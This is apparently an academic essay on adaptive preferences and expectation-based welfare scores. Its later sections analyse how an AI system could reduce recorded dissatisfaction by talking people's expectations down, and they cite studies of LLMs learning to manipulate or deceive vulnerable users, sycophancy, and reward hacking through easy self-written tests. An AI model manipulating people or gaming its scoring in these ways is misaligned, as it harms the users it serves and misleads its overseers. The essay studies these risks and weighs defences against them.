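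The first step applies to fewer people than it may seem to. Enoch (2020), in *False Consciousness for Liberals, Part I*, imagines a teenager whose first choice of career is composing music, followed by philosophy and then law. She learns that she lacks the talent to compose and chooses philosophy. Her preferences haven't adapted, because she always preferred philosophy to law. They would have adapted only if she came to prefer philosophy even to a successful career in music. Likewise, Ben's choice of 30 over 20 doesn't show that he has stopped wanting 55.

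People can also be content without changing what they want. Enoch cites research on patients with a permanent colostomy, an opening in the abdomen through which waste passes into a bag. They are happier than they expected to be, and happier than patients whose colostomy is temporary, but they would still prefer to live without one. A system that measured only satisfaction would miss this preference, so it should also find out whether people would choose something else if they could have it.

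The second step is more controversial. Elster had no objection to "character planning", in which people deliberately fit their goals to their circumstances. Colburn (2011), in *Autonomy and adaptive preferences*, tries to explain why this differs from the fox's change of mind. The fox can believe the grapes are sour only while he doesn't realise he believes it because they are out of reach. Colburn calls this a covert influence, since it has to stay hidden to work, and argues that it prevents people from deciding for themselves what is valuable. Someone who plans her character, by contrast, knows why her goals have changed.

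*Colburn on covert influences* (2011) replies that Colburn's argument doesn't show that anything is wrong with preferences formed this way. A preference with a hidden cause can indeed turn out well. Someone may have started to enjoy walking only because he couldn't afford the bus, without noticing the connection, and walking may still be good for him. So a hidden cause is a reason to investigate a preference, but it doesn't prove that the preference is mistaken.

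### Reasonable adaptation and disrespect

Another objection is that adapting is often sensible. A person who spends her life longing for what she can't have is usually worse off than one who finds something else to value. Breakey notes in *Adaptive Preferences and the Hellenistic Insight* that few writers would completely dismiss preferences that people have scaled back to what is possible.

Dismissing them can also be disrespectful. A woman may eat too little so that her husband and sons can have more than enough. In *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Empowerment* (2011), Serene Khader argues that outsiders too readily assume such women don't value themselves. The woman may know that she needs more food but accept less to keep her place in a family she depends on. If so, taking away her best option without giving her a better one makes her worse off. Khader still thinks outsiders may question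 choices that conflict with a person's basic flourishing, but that they should do so with the people concerned.

Disabled people often face the same kind of dismissal. Many say their disability doesn't make their lives worse, and others assume they have merely adapted. Elizabeth Barnes argues that Nussbaum's approach would wrongly exclude many of their preferences as adaptive. If a deaf woman says she wouldn't want to hear, calling her preference adaptive assumes that hearing would be better for her, which is the point in dispute. *Disability, rationality, and justice* (2018) describes widespread mistrust of such groups as a serious injustice, but warns that injustice may also go unnoticed if we take every report of satisfaction at face value.

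Begon's *What are Adaptive Preferences?* (2015) offers a way to resolve this conflict by distinguishing preferences that are a poor guide to a person's interests from those that are a poor guide to what others owe her. The second kind need not be irrational. Colburn mentions someone who is always hungry and deliberately cultivates a taste for cheap food so that she can eat as much as possible. Her plan is intelligent and she fully understands it. But if she has a claim to enough food, her liking for cheap food doesn't cancel it.

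A designer can therefore accept Ben's word that he is content with 30 and still record that he is 30 points below his entitlement. This respects his judgment about his own life without using it as a reason to give him less. This approach works less well for needs, since the designer must sometimes decide whether something would seriously harm Ben even though he doesn't consider it harmful.

### Four ways of lowering a hope

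Lowering an expectation may help a person, wrong her or do neither. In each of the following cases, Ana gets 60 and comes to expect 60 instead of 80, so her gain-loss score rises from 20 to 60.

- Correcting a false hope: Ana thinks that a new job will bring her to 80. The system tells her that it was never going to bring her above 60, before she rents a flat she can't afford.
- Helping her accept an unavoidable loss: An illness permanently limits Ana to 60, and a counsellor helps her plan a good life at that level.
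- Inducing resignation: Ana could get back to 80 by appealing against a decision, and she knows this. The system keeps reminding her, truthfully, that most people in her position have 60 and never appeal, until she no longer sees the point.
- Deceiving her: The system tells Ana that she has no right of appeal, although she does.

Since the score can't distinguish these cases, a designer needs other tests. The first is whether the system has given Ana only accurate beliefs, including about her options. The second is whether anyone could have prevented the loss without leaving someone else worse off than Ana would have been. The third is whether Ana would accept the influence if she knew how it worked and what it was for.

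| | True? | Loss unavoidable? | Would Ana endorse it if informed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correcting a false hope | Yes | Yes | Usually |
| Accepting an unavoidable loss | Yes | Yes | Yes, if she wants help |
| Inducing resignation | Yes | No | Probably not |
| Deceiving | No | No | Almost certainly not |

A truth test alone would permit the system to induce resignation in Ana, because the system tells her nothing false. Colburn's discussion of advertising suggests a test for endorsement. He uses Roger Crisp's example of a cosmetic that sells because buyers unconsciously link it with adventure. If the advertisement openly told adventurous people to buy the cosmetic, it would look ridiculous and stop working. The designer can similarly ask whether the message to Ana would still work if it ended with "We are telling you this so that you won't appeal." A correction about her job would still work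 if its purpose were stated, because that purpose is to help her plan.

Endorsement isn't enough by itself either. Colburn discusses Marilyn Friedman's example of a woman who doesn't want to wash the dishes but wishes she wanted to, because she grew up believing that wives should obey. She might endorse an influence that made her more obedient, but her upbringing would have shaped that endorsement too. The same problem arises if the system asks Ana for her endorsement only after she has given up hoping for 80. It should ask her before then, or ask people in a similar position who haven't received the message.

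The avoidability test is hardest to apply when several people share a budget. Ana gets 60 under option R. The system could give her 80 by choosing P, but that would leave Ben with 30, so her loss under R counts as unavoidable. If P left Ben with 61, Ana's loss would count as avoidable, but Ben might still have a stronger claim to the money. The designer can't settle such a case without deciding what Ana and Ben are entitled to or need.

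The tests can also conflict. Suppose Ana has taken an exam and asks a friend to tell her that she probably failed, so that she won't be disappointed. The friend knows that she did well, so he would be telling her something false, but she asked for it and it can't change her mark. He may reasonably agree. Agreeing to such requests is riskier for a system that serves thousands of people, because it can't easily tell who wants this treatment and who will act on the false information.

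Finally, a system may have to tell people about a loss that it could have avoided. If it has decided to give Ana 60, she should know early enough to change her plans, even if the decision was wrong. Telling her is then permissible, but it doesn't make up for the decision. Her relief at avoiding a surprise may count as a small benefit, for as long as the disappointment would have lasted, but the system should still keep the avoidable loss of 20 on record.

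### What people stop trying to get

People also act on their predictions. If Ana thinks she can still get more than 60, she may appeal, retrain or look for another job, much as the students in Bonn worked longer when they could hope for a larger sum.

Suppose an appeal would leave Ana 2 points worse off in the first year and bring her up to 70 in each of the next four. She appeals if she still hopes for 80, but not if the system has convinced her that 60 is all she can get.

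| Over five years | Total outcome | Total gain-loss score |
|---|---|---|
| Ana expects 80 and appeals | 338 | 214 |
| Ana expects 60 and doesn't appeal | 300 | 300 |

Lowering Ana's hopes improves her score by 86 points but reduces her actual outcome by 38 points. The German simulations don't include this danger, because Reck and Seibold treat the reference point as separate from people's beliefs about their options. Raising the retirement age doesn't make workers think they can't retire earlier, whereas Ana stops appealing because she thinks an appeal would fail.

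High hopes can also lead people to waste effort. If no appeal could succeed, Ana would lose the 2 points for nothing, and she would be better off knowing this. Accurate information about her chances helps her avoid both mistakes, even if it leaves her more dissatisfied for a while.

Complaints also matter to other people. If Ben complains that the clinic keeps losing his bookings, the staff may find a fault that affects a hundred patients. If he has learned to expect lost bookings and says nothing, the clinic will record less dissatisfaction while the other patients go on missing their appointments.

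## How an AI system can lower measured dissatisfaction by changing expectations

The clinic's record improves when Ben stops complaining, although nobody planned his silence. An AI system trained to reduce recorded dissatisfaction could produce such silence on a large scale, because its score improves whether people get more or expect less.

### Raising outcomes or lowering expectations

While a person is below the reference point, raising their outcome u by 1 and lowering their reference point r by 1 both reduce the shortfall by 1, so the system's choice between them depends on cost. Suppose it costs £50 to improve Chi's outcome by a point and 1p to send a message. If one recipient in twenty believes the message and expects 10 points less, each message lowers expectations by half a point on average. Lowering expectations then costs 2p a point, 2,500 times less than improving outcomes, so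 persuasion can be the cheapest way to reduce shortfalls even if most recipients don't believe the message.

Giving the outcome some weight of its own reduces the benefit of lowering expectations but doesn't prevent the system from doing it. Under the gain-loss formula with η at 1 and λ at 2.5, raising the outcome of someone below her reference point by one point adds 3.5 to her score, while lowering her expectation by one point adds 2.5. The system still does better by persuading her to expect less if lowering her expectation by a point takes less than about 71% of the resources needed to raise her outcome by a point.

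A message can't change r if r is a level recorded in the past, a legal claim or a medical need. But if the system learns about claims and needs by asking people, its messages can still change their answers.

### Talking Chi down

In the shared example, when Chi expects 80, the minimax rule selects Q, which leaves her and Ana each 10 points short. The rule selects P if Chi expects only 60. Suppose Chi reads the system's messages and Ana ignores them, so the system can lower Chi's expectation from 80 to 60.

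| | Chi expects 80 | Chi expects 60 |
|---|---|---|
| Choice | Q | P |
| Outcomes for Ana, Ben and Chi | 75, 30, 70 | 80, 30, 60 |
| Total outcome | 175 | 170 |
| Largest shortfall from current expectations | 10 | 5 |
| Largest shortfall from original expectations | 10 | 20 |

Chi loses 10 points, Ana gains 5, and the recorded shortfall halves. Measured from what people expected at the start, it doubles.

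The system doesn't have to lower Chi's expectation all the way to 60. P becomes the better option as soon as Chi expects less than 70, and the score stops improving at 65, because Ana is then just as disappointed as Chi. Under a rule that adds up the shortfalls, P becomes the better option once Chi expects less than 65.

If Ana also listened, the system could lower both women's expectations by 10 points and keep Q. Nobody's outcome would change, and the recorded shortfall would be zero. Chi therefore ends up with less only because she trusts the system and Ana doesn't.

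The message to Chi may turn out accurate. Suppose the system tells her in January that people in her position will get about 60. This is false at the time, because the rule would otherwise have given her 70. But once she believes it, the rule selects P and she gets 60. An auditor who compared the forecast with the outcome would find no error.

The system can also change expectations without telling people what to expect. Franklin, Ashton and colleagues (2022), in *Recognising the importance of preference change*, argue that people's preferences often follow from what they do, which depends on the options in front of them. A housing service that shows Chi only small flats may get her used to choosing between them. *Constructive Alignment* reviews research in which the wording and order of survey questions changed the preferences people reported. Asking Chi "Would you be satisfied with 60?"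 may lower her hopes while appearing only to measure them.

### A model in which people's standards change

The usual mathematical model for making a series of decisions is the Markov decision process, which has a fixed reward function that scores every action in every situation. In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) let the score also depend on a person's "cognitive state", which includes the preferences, beliefs and emotions that affect how she judges what happens. Each action can change both the situation and this state.

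Influence can be defined by comparison with a system that does nothing. People's standards change anyway, so a policy (a rule for choosing actions) influences someone only if their standards develop differently than they would have with an inactive system. An objective creates an influence incentive if every policy that scores best on it influences the person. Side effects count as influence, even if the system doesn't represent the person's standards or aim to change them.

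If Chi would have gone on expecting 80, persuading her to expect 60 counts as influence. So does warning her in March about a pay cut that she would otherwise have discovered in June. The definition therefore covers more than manipulation. It is also hard to apply to a service people already depend on, because switching the service off would change their expectations too. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that it can be hard to say what inaction means in practice.

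Carroll and colleagues' main example concerns Bob, who doesn't believe in conspiracy theories. At each step, the system either leaves him alone or shows him conspiracy content, which turns him into a believer. He now rates being left alone at 10 and seeing the content at −100. As a believer, he would rate seeing it at 100 and being left alone at −100. Suppose the system adds up the ratings Bob gives at each step, which Carroll and colleagues call real-time reward.

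| Number of steps | Always leave Bob alone | Always show the content |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | −100 |
| 2 | 20 | 0 |
| 3 | 30 | 100 |
| 10 | 100 | 800 |

Leaving Bob alone is best over one or two steps, but converting him is best over three or more, because his later approval outweighs his initial objection. Carroll and colleagues argue that recommender systems trained on clicks over time have roughly this objective, since each click comes from the user as she is at that moment.

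The ratings alone don't show that converting Bob is wrong. Carroll and colleagues use the same ratings for Diana, who is lying tired on the sofa and doesn't want her AI trainer to nudge her into exercising. Once she has more energy, she is glad of the nudges. Many people would approve of influencing Diana but not Bob, even though the model is identical. So no formula that uses only these ratings can give the answer those people want in both cases.

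### Long horizons

The horizon is the number of steps over which the system adds up its score. Carroll and colleagues prove that, in a simple class of cases, a long enough horizon leads the system to influence the person. In these cases, there are finitely many situations, an action taken in a given situation always has the same effect, and the person can move from one cognitive state to another but never back.

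The theorem applies when the system can get a higher long-run average rating per step after moving the person to her second state than the best it can get while she stays in her first. In that case, for any sufficiently long horizon, every best policy under real-time reward moves her.

Reaching the second state takes a limited number of steps, so the loss is limited, while the advantage continues for as long as the system operates. If the total loss is C and the advantage is g per step, influence produces a net gain after more than C/g steps. Suppose lowering Chi's expectations annoys her so much that her ratings drop by 50 points in total, but then removes a shortfall of 10 points every month. The system recovers the loss after five months and gains from the sixth.

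The theorem doesn't cover Bob, who can stop being a believer, and it may not cover Chi either. If her hopes recover every three months, the system has to persuade her again each time. This is worthwhile for the system only if the effort of each round counts for less than the 30 points of shortfall it removes.

A short horizon doesn't always protect against influence. Some influence works immediately, as when a misleading headline gets a click. A system may also act as if it had a long horizon when its designers think it has a short one. Carroll and colleagues describe a recommender that picks one item at a time by predicting a long-term measure, as YouTube did in 2016 with the time people would spend watching in a session. If its developers keep retraining it on the results and its predictions are accurate enough, its choices approach those of a system that plans ahead. The same could happen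 with a benefits service that picks each message by its predicted effect on satisfaction at the end of the year.

### The reference point as part of a cognitive state

To fit the reference point into this model, let the expectation r be part of the person's cognitive state, and let her rating be minus her shortfall. Lowering r then never lowers her rating of a given outcome, and it raises the rating whenever the outcome fell short of the original r.

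Another example from Carroll and colleagues shows how this can override what a person wants in either state. In her original state, she rates being left alone at 5 and being influenced at 0. Once influenced, she rates being left alone at 25 and further influence at 20. In both states she prefers being left alone by 5 points, but once influenced she rates both options 20 points higher. Over three steps, leaving her alone therefore gives a total rating of 15, while influencing her twice and then stopping gives 0 + 20 + 25 = 45.

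If the system uses plain gaps and counts surpluses, lowering the reference point r by 20 makes every option look 20 points better and leaves their order unchanged.

Applying the model to expectations stretches it slightly, because an expectation is a belief about the world. Carroll and colleagues think it strange to treat a change in someone's beliefs as a change in her reward function, although they add that current methods for learning what people want mix the two. The distinction matters little for a shortfall score, because the formula includes the belief.

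Lowering a person's target does not reduce their disappointment if they always fall short by the same amount. In one example, Charlie always drinks one unit of water a day less than he aims for. He aims for two units, drinks one, and is disappointed. The AI system can only raise his target, by making him anxious about dehydration. Even if it could lower the target to one unit, he would drink nothing and be just as disappointed.

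More generally, suppose that lowering a person's expectation by one point also lowers her outcome by k points, because she tries less hard. Her shortfall then falls by only 1 − k points. Charlie's k is 1, so the shortfall stays the same. When Ana gave up her appeal, her expectation fell by 20 points and her average outcome over five years fell by 7.6, so her k is about 0.4. Each point off her expectation reduces her shortfall by about 0.6 points and makes her about 0.4 points worse off. A system that measures only the shortfall records an improvement whenever k is below 1.

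### Ratings given at the end

If a developer asks people for one overall rating at the end instead of adding up ratings along the way, the AI system has even more incentive to influence them, because their state of mind at the end determines how every earlier step counts. A single final rating can still seem sensible, since people are often better at judging an experience in hindsight.

With a single step, the result in Bob's case is now different. If the system leaves him alone, he rates that at 10. If it shows him the content, he ends the step as a believer and rates what happened at 100. His objection beforehand would have taken 100 points off the system's score under real-time reward, but this objective doesn't include it. Carroll and colleagues call this objective a "carte blanche" for influence.

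Chi's annoyance would similarly go unrecorded if the system asked for her rating only in December and by then she thought that expecting 80 had been foolish. Monthly ratings would capture her anger at being talked into expecting less, which would lower the score while it lasted.

Carroll and colleagues see a resemblance to the usual way of training language models with human feedback, in which raters read complete answers and compare them. A model can earn approval by being useful, but also by flattering the rater, sounding authoritative or leaving out information that would make her object. The resemblance depends on simplifying assumptions. A rater who spends a minute on an answer about tax law probably doesn't change her standards much, so most of the approval the model gains may come from exploiting the standards she already has.

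### Models trained on approval

Training language models on people's approval can reward flattery, known as sycophancy, as well as usefulness. OpenAI withdrew an update to its model GPT-4o in April 2025 because the model had become too flattering. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, the company partly blamed a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which had weakened the signal that limited flattery.

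Williams, Carroll and colleagues studied a more serious version in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024). They trained language models on feedback from simulated users, some of whom gave positive feedback when manipulated. The models reliably learned to manipulate or deceive those users. Even when only 2% of users were vulnerable, the models learned to recognise them and behaved well with everyone else. Further safety training, or filtering out bad answers with another model, helped in some settings but led to subtler manipulation in others.

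This resembles the case of Chi and Ana, in which the system gained by influencing only the person who listened. It also means an average over all users could look normal. But the experimenters chose how the simulated users would respond, so the study doesn't show how often real people reward manipulation. The models also earned approval directly. Neither case involved a score for the gap between what people expected and what they got, so both are only indirect evidence about a system that minimises shortfalls.

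### Persuasive ability

An incentive has little effect unless the system can persuade people. In a June 2026 preprint, *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, Hackenburg and colleagues reported that AI systems were more persuasive than champion debaters and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to donate real money.

Persuading someone to donate to a charity differs from persuading her that she will get less. Chi has information about her job and her employer that the system may lack, so she should be harder to convince than someone with no firm view about a charity. But a system that allocates benefits or appointments has better information than anyone about what it is likely to give people. They have good reason to believe its forecasts, so it may need very little persuasive skill to lower their expectations.

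### Labels that change expectations

Several experiments have changed people's expectations of a product without changing the product. Kosch, Welsch and colleagues (2022), in *The Placebo Effect of Artificial Intelligence in Human-Computer Interaction*, gave 369 people word puzzles online. They told one group that an AI was adapting the difficulty by watching them through their webcams, and another that it was adapting to their mistakes. A third group expected no help. None of the groups actually received any. Both descriptions raised people's expectations of how well they would do, but the groups didn't differ significantly in how many mistakes they made.

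In a second experiment, 100 people solved puzzles both with and without the imaginary webcam system. They rated their performance higher when they thought the system was helping, but again the error rate didn't change significantly. Kosch and colleagues call this a placebo effect, because the benefit came from the belief alone. People with higher expectations also solved more puzzles, but this doesn't show that confidence helped them, since people who are good at puzzles have reason to expect more.

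von Felten, Müller and Schöning (2026), in *AI Washing Inflates Expected Performance but Not Interaction Outcomes*, used an ordinary computer mouse. Twenty-eight students clicked on targets three times with the same mouse. Once they used it without any claims about AI, once they believed that machine learning was correcting their movements, and once they believed that it was also using signals from a sensor under their other hand.

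| | Plain mouse | "Predictive AI" | "AI with biosensor" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected performance (1–7) | 3.61 | 5.57 | 5.64 |
| Workload afterwards (0–100, lower is better) | 39.2 | 37.6 | 35.7 |
| Usability afterwards (0–100) | 83.2 | 82.7 | 73.3 |
| Speed and accuracy (bits per second) | 5.54 | 5.57 | 5.60 |
| Clicks that missed | 9.0% | 8.2% | 9.0% |

The labels raised expectations by about 2 points out of 7, but von Felten and colleagues found no reliable difference in anything they measured afterwards. In interviews, however, many participants described the "predictive" mouse as smoother or faster, and none suspected a trick. The biosensor's lower usability score could reflect disappointment after an elaborate promise, or the nuisance of keeping a hand on the sensor, and the statistical tests gave conflicting results on whether the difference was real. With only 28 participants, the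 study could easily have missed small effects.

As with public services, whether a system gains by raising or lowering expectations therefore depends on how it is scored. A system scored on ratings could gain by promising more, as in the second puzzle experiment. But promising more could hurt a system scored on shortfall. If expected and actual performance with the mouse were measured on the same scale, the AI labels could have increased the computed shortfall by as much as 2 points, even though the mouse was the same.

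Lowering expectations can also make ratings worse. *AI enhances our performance, I have no doubt this one will do* (Kloft, Welsch and colleagues, 2023) describes an experiment by Halbhuber and others that changed what players believed about the delay in a video game. Players with negative expectations performed worse and enjoyed the game less. Promising too much can also lower ratings. In an experiment by Michalco and others, cited by Kosch and colleagues, seeing positive reviews before playing raised people's ratings if the game was enjoyable but lowered them if it wasn't.

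### Resistance, experience and other sources

People don't always lower their expectations of an AI system when they are told it performs badly. Kloft and colleagues told about half of their 66 participants that a system had made earlier users perform worse and feel more stressed, and that it was "unreliable" and "risky". They still expected to do better at a letter-recognition task with the system than without it. The negative description didn't lower expectations in an online repetition with 95 people either.

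This is good evidence that a short warning can fail, at least when people already have high hopes for a technology. It is weaker evidence about a system that talks to Chi for months and can adjust its message to her replies. *Constructive Alignment* cites research showing that making a choice changes people's later preferences mostly when those preferences were weak or uncertain. If expectations work the same way, Chi's vague hope of a better flat is easier to lower than her expectation of a salary written into her contract.

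Resistance also tends to limit persuasion without preventing it. Suppose that lowering Chi's expectation costs £20 for the first point, £40 for the second, £60 for the third and so on, while improving her outcome still costs £50 a point. To close a 10-point gap, the system lowers her expectation by 2 points for £60 and improves her outcome by 8 points for £400. This costs £460 instead of £500, and Chi's outcome is 2 points worse than if her expectation had been fixed.

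Another objection is that people learn from what happens to them. Carroll and colleagues give the example of clickbait, which gets more clicks at first but makes users distrust later recommendations. A system with a longer horizon takes this loss of trust into account, which they report is partly why YouTube explored longer horizons. A system that misled people about their prospects might likewise lose their trust and, as a result, its ability to persuade them.

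This works much better against promises that are too high than against forecasts that are too low. If the system tells Chi to expect 90 and she gets 70, she can see that it was wrong. If it tells her to expect 60 and the rule then gives her 60, her experience confirms the forecast, and she never sees the 70 she would have had under Q. Even if she gets more than the system predicted, she is likely to be pleased rather than suspicious.

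Colleagues, friends, unions and journalists also influence what people expect. If Chi learns that someone in her position got 70 last year, she may expect 70 again. How much this protects people in general depends on the rule for combining shortfalls. Suppose 100 people are each 10 points short, and the system persuades 99 of them to expect 10 points less. The sum of the shortfalls drops from 1,000 to 10, but the largest shortfall is still 10. Under the minimax rule, one person who refuses to expect less can therefore keep the measured shortfall from falling.

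However, that person may be the only one to benefit. The system can now bring the largest shortfall to zero by improving one outcome instead of 100, so it has no reason to help the 99 people who believed it. People who get all their information about a service from the system that runs it are the most likely to be among those 99.

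## Keeping the reference point out of the system's reach

A designer could protect those 99 people by measuring shortfall from a record, a legal claim or a medical need instead of a hope. But a system that makes decisions about people's lives can change these too.

### How each reference point can move

| Reference point | How a system could move it | Effect in the shared example | Who could notice |
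|---|---|---|---|
| Status quo | Change people's circumstances, then measure again | After a cut from 80 to 70, Ana's next shortfall starts from 70 | Anyone with the old records |
| Expectation | Give gloomy forecasts, show few options or ask leading questions | Chi expects 60 instead of 80, and the rule switches from Q to P | Someone who asked Chi beforehand |
| Entitlement | Interpret a rule narrowly, or persuade people that they have no claim | Ben loses his claim to 60, and the rule switches from R to P or Q | A lawyer or an appeals body |
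| Need | Influence whoever sets the threshold, or make people dependent on a service | Officials lower Ben's need from 45 to 30, and P and Q now meet every need as well as S | A doctor who checks for actual harm |

Expectations are the easiest reference point to change unnoticed, because they leave no record unless somebody asks about them. The 2026 paper *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* calls gradual changes of this kind "preference laundering" and warns that users can end up wanting what the system is pursuing, so that it seems to be serving their wishes.

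Changing an entitlement or a need usually involves an institution, which makes the change more visible but also more rewarding for the system. Suppose an official relies on the system's reports to set a threshold for 10,000 people. Persuading her to lower it by 5 points removes up to 50,000 points of shortfall. This is cheaper than lowering expectations by the same total through messages if influencing her costs less than £1,000, at the earlier price of 2p a point.

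Dependence has the opposite effect, adding to what people need. If the system manages Ben's medication for so long that he forgets how to do it himself, he now needs that help. The system can easily provide it. Any plan to replace the system would leave him with a shortfall, so a rule based on needs favours keeping it.

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives for a system whose users' standards can change. They find that each either rewards undesirable influence in some cases or is too cautious to be useful. Judging each moment by the user's standards at the time, or every moment by the user's final standards, rewards influence most directly. The other six objectives try to avoid this, and a designer can apply them to a reference point.

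### Freezing the reference point

The simplest remedy is to ask people, before the system starts, what they expect, and to use that answer from then on. Lowering Chi's hopes from 80 to 60 then doesn't reduce the measured shortfall, because the system still measures from 80.

But people also change their minds for good reasons. Suppose Ben expects 30 in January and learns from a friend in March that he is entitled to 60. He would get 45 based on his new expectation, but he gets 30 based on his January answer.

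A system can also act to keep an old standard in place. If Bob already believes in conspiracy theories when the system records his standards, its best policy is to keep showing him conspiracy content, and to convert him again if he stops believing. Carroll and colleagues add that asking him again periodically may not help, because by then he may repeat the standard that the system has maintained.

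Freezing the standard doesn't remove all of the system's influence either. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it makes him unhappy. A system that uses his original standards encourages him to become a poet, and he hates it. Similarly, suppose Chi's January answer concerned only her income. The system could steer her into a job that pays what she hoped for but takes up all her evenings. She would then care about her lost free time, but she would have no shortfall by the frozen standard.

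Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, model the cost of relying on outdated records. In their simulations, 1,000 people each have an AI assistant with a record of their values. People adjust to changing circumstances, but the assistant pulls them towards its record, which itself follows them with a delay. For one person and a steady rate of change, they derive

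lag = v(α + λ) / (λw).

The lag is how far the person's values trail the values that would suit her circumstances. Here v is how fast circumstances change, α is how strongly the assistant pulls, λ is how fast its record catches up with the person, and w is how fast she learns from experience. The table uses the default values w = 0.05 and α = 0.1, and gives the lag as the number of steps she is behind.

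| Assistant | Steps behind |
|---|---|
| None | 20 |
| Fast updating (λ = 0.5) | 24 |
| Default updating (λ = 0.1) | 40 |
| Slow updating (λ = 0.01) | 220 |
| Frozen record (λ = 0) | Grows for as long as circumstances keep changing |

After a sudden change, recovery also took much longer when the assistant influenced people strongly and updated its record slowly. People kept using it in the meantime because, in the model, they judge an assistant by whether it agrees with them, and they and the assistant were out of date in the same way.

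These results depend on the assumption that assistants pull people towards their past values. Tomašev and colleagues cite experiments in which AI changed people's opinions, but those don't show that the change is usually towards past values. Their assistants also can't improve a score by influencing anyone. If a shortfall-minimising system updated its record quickly, that would reduce the pull towards past values, but lowering Chi's hopes would again immediately improve the system's score.

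A designer could instead update the record only for some kinds of change. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) distinguishes legitimate changes in people's moral preferences, which AI developers should take into account, from illegitimate ones, which they may want to ignore. It argues that telling them apart requires knowing why the preference changed. A designer can't tell from the date of a survey whether an answer changed because of something a friend said, as with Ben, or something the system said, as with Chi.

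### What people would have expected without the system

One way to separate the two is to estimate what each person would expect now if the system had done nothing. Ben would have talked to his friend anyway, so his new expectation of 60 counts. Chi would still expect 80, so 80 remains her reference point.

Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, provide a general method. They describe part of a situation as "delicate" if it is hard to say what a system should want for it and easy to do harm by deliberately changing it. People's political beliefs are one example. The system gets credit for an action's effects only if they don't pass through the delicate part. If Chi's expectation is delicate, the calculation goes as follows:

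1. Predict her outcome if the system sends the gloomy message and then chooses P. This is 60.
2. Predict what she would expect if the system sent nothing. This is 80.
3. Subtract the first number from the second, which gives a shortfall of 20.

Under Q, the same calculation gives 10. The message no longer makes P look better, so the system has no reason to send it.

A designer can estimate the second number by simulating a trusted default policy, using a rule for how expectations usually develop, or assuming that expectations stay the same. The last option freezes the reference point, so freezing is a special case of this method.

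How often the designer renews the estimate also matters. In one of Farquhar and colleagues' examples, a person blocks a shortcut to an ice cream. An ordinary agent pushes the person into a river, but the agent they designed takes the long way round. If the person has already fallen in by accident, however, that agent takes the shortcut. Similarly, a shortfall system that resets its baseline before each decision would treat any accidental drop in Chi's expectations as its new starting point, as a rolling date does with the status quo.

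Removing the incentive doesn't prevent these accidents. Farquhar and colleagues tested their method in a simulated recommender system, in which users became more interested in whatever they saw. The method slowed the change in users' preferences but didn't stop it, with little loss of accuracy. Even random recommendations changed preferences somewhat. A housing service that shows Chi small flats because nothing else is available could lower her hopes in the same way. The method is therefore safe only if unintended effects are usually harmless, which Farquhar and colleagues say is difficult to prove.

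The estimate is also uncertain. Beyond a single step, experiments alone can't determine the effects the method needs, so the designer has to rely on a simulation or further assumptions. Someone also has to observe people's beliefs and decide which are delicate, and that decision is partly a moral one.

Another approach is to ask a predictive model what would happen if nobody ever saw its answer. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) proposes such questions to avoid self-fulfilling predictions. The January forecast that Chi would get 60, for example, came true only because she believed it. If the model assumes that she never receives the forecast, it should predict 70. But according to the paper, any probability may look valid if the imagined situation contradicts the model's training data. There may also be little evidence about a world without a service that everyone has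 used for years.

Even a perfect estimate of what people would expect without the system would ignore the system's good influence on their expectations. Suppose Ben would never have heard of his benefit without the system. Under a rule based on his current expectation, telling him about it increases his measured shortfall, so the system has a reason not to tell him. A baseline without the system removes this penalty, but it also leaves r at 30 after he learns the truth, so the rule still gives the system no reason to give him more.

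### Limits on influence

A stricter designer could forbid any policy that changes how people's expectations develop. Carroll and colleagues include such a constraint in their comparison, and under it the system may only do nothing in most of their examples. A clinic's system could hardly operate this way, since even an appointment letter changes what a patient expects.

*Constructive Alignment* proposes limiting, rather than banning, differences between people's standards under the system and their standards under a baseline policy. One limit applies to the difference in each period and another to the total over time. Suppose the limits for Chi's expectation are 5 points in any month and 20 points in total. The system could then keep her expectation 4 points below the baseline for five months. The baseline could be something other than inaction, such as a human tutor for a tutoring system.

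The limit protects the allocation only if it is smaller than the shift in expectations that would change the choice. The rule switches from Q to P once Chi expects less than 70, so a limit of 5 points would protect her, but a limit of 15 wouldn't. The designer therefore has to look at the available options before setting the limit.

The proposed formula also misses some changes in expectations, because it compares averages over possible futures. A message with an even chance of raising or lowering Chi's expectation by 20 points leaves the average unchanged, so it would use none of the allowance. Measuring the size of the difference in each possible future before averaging would correct this.

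A limit on the amount of influence applies equally to a truthful warning and a lie. *Constructive Alignment* therefore also requires that the system not increase, on average, factual errors in beliefs that shape people's preferences. If Chi wrongly believes that her employer is about to expand, correcting her meets this condition, although it could still exceed the limit on influence. The condition rules out the January forecast, provided that auditors compare it with the 70 she would otherwise have received. *Constructive Alignment* acknowledges that its baseline of no intervention works badly where people are already on a harmful path, as with addiction or discrimination.

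### Short horizons and an overseer's approval

Shortening the system's planning horizon removes the incentive only for influence whose benefits come later, and it makes useful long-term plans harder to learn. In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) try to solve the second problem by having an overseer judge how useful each step is likely to be in the long run. They train the system on that judgment and the immediate reward, but not on later rewards. The system can then carry out long plans if the overseer understands and approves of each step.

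Their programming experiment closely resembles the problem of a movable reference point. A language model wrote tests and then a program that had to pass them. With ordinary training, it learned to write tests that were correct but far too easy, much as a system might persuade Chi to expect little before deciding what she gets. It scored well in training, but its programs did badly on a separate set of better tests. The new method lowered its training scores and improved its programs' results on the separate tests.

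In a benefits system, the message to Chi and the allocation would be separate steps. The overseer would judge the message by whether it seemed accurate and useful to her, and the system would gain nothing from the smaller shortfall that followed. This only works if the overseer doesn't base approval on results. If she approved of messages because they had reduced complaints by the end of the year, the system would again gain from people resigning themselves to less.

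Farquhar and colleagues say their method can't prevent abuses that are rewarded within a single step, such as flattery. If a message lowers Chi's expectation and the system measures her shortfall in the same step, the system still has an incentive to send it. The system also has an incentive to mislead the overseer, who will find it hard to check thousands of forecasts. And the method rules out good plans that the overseer doesn't understand. Farquhar and colleagues don't recommend it for current systems, where they would try closer monitoring first.

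### Results that every standard prefers

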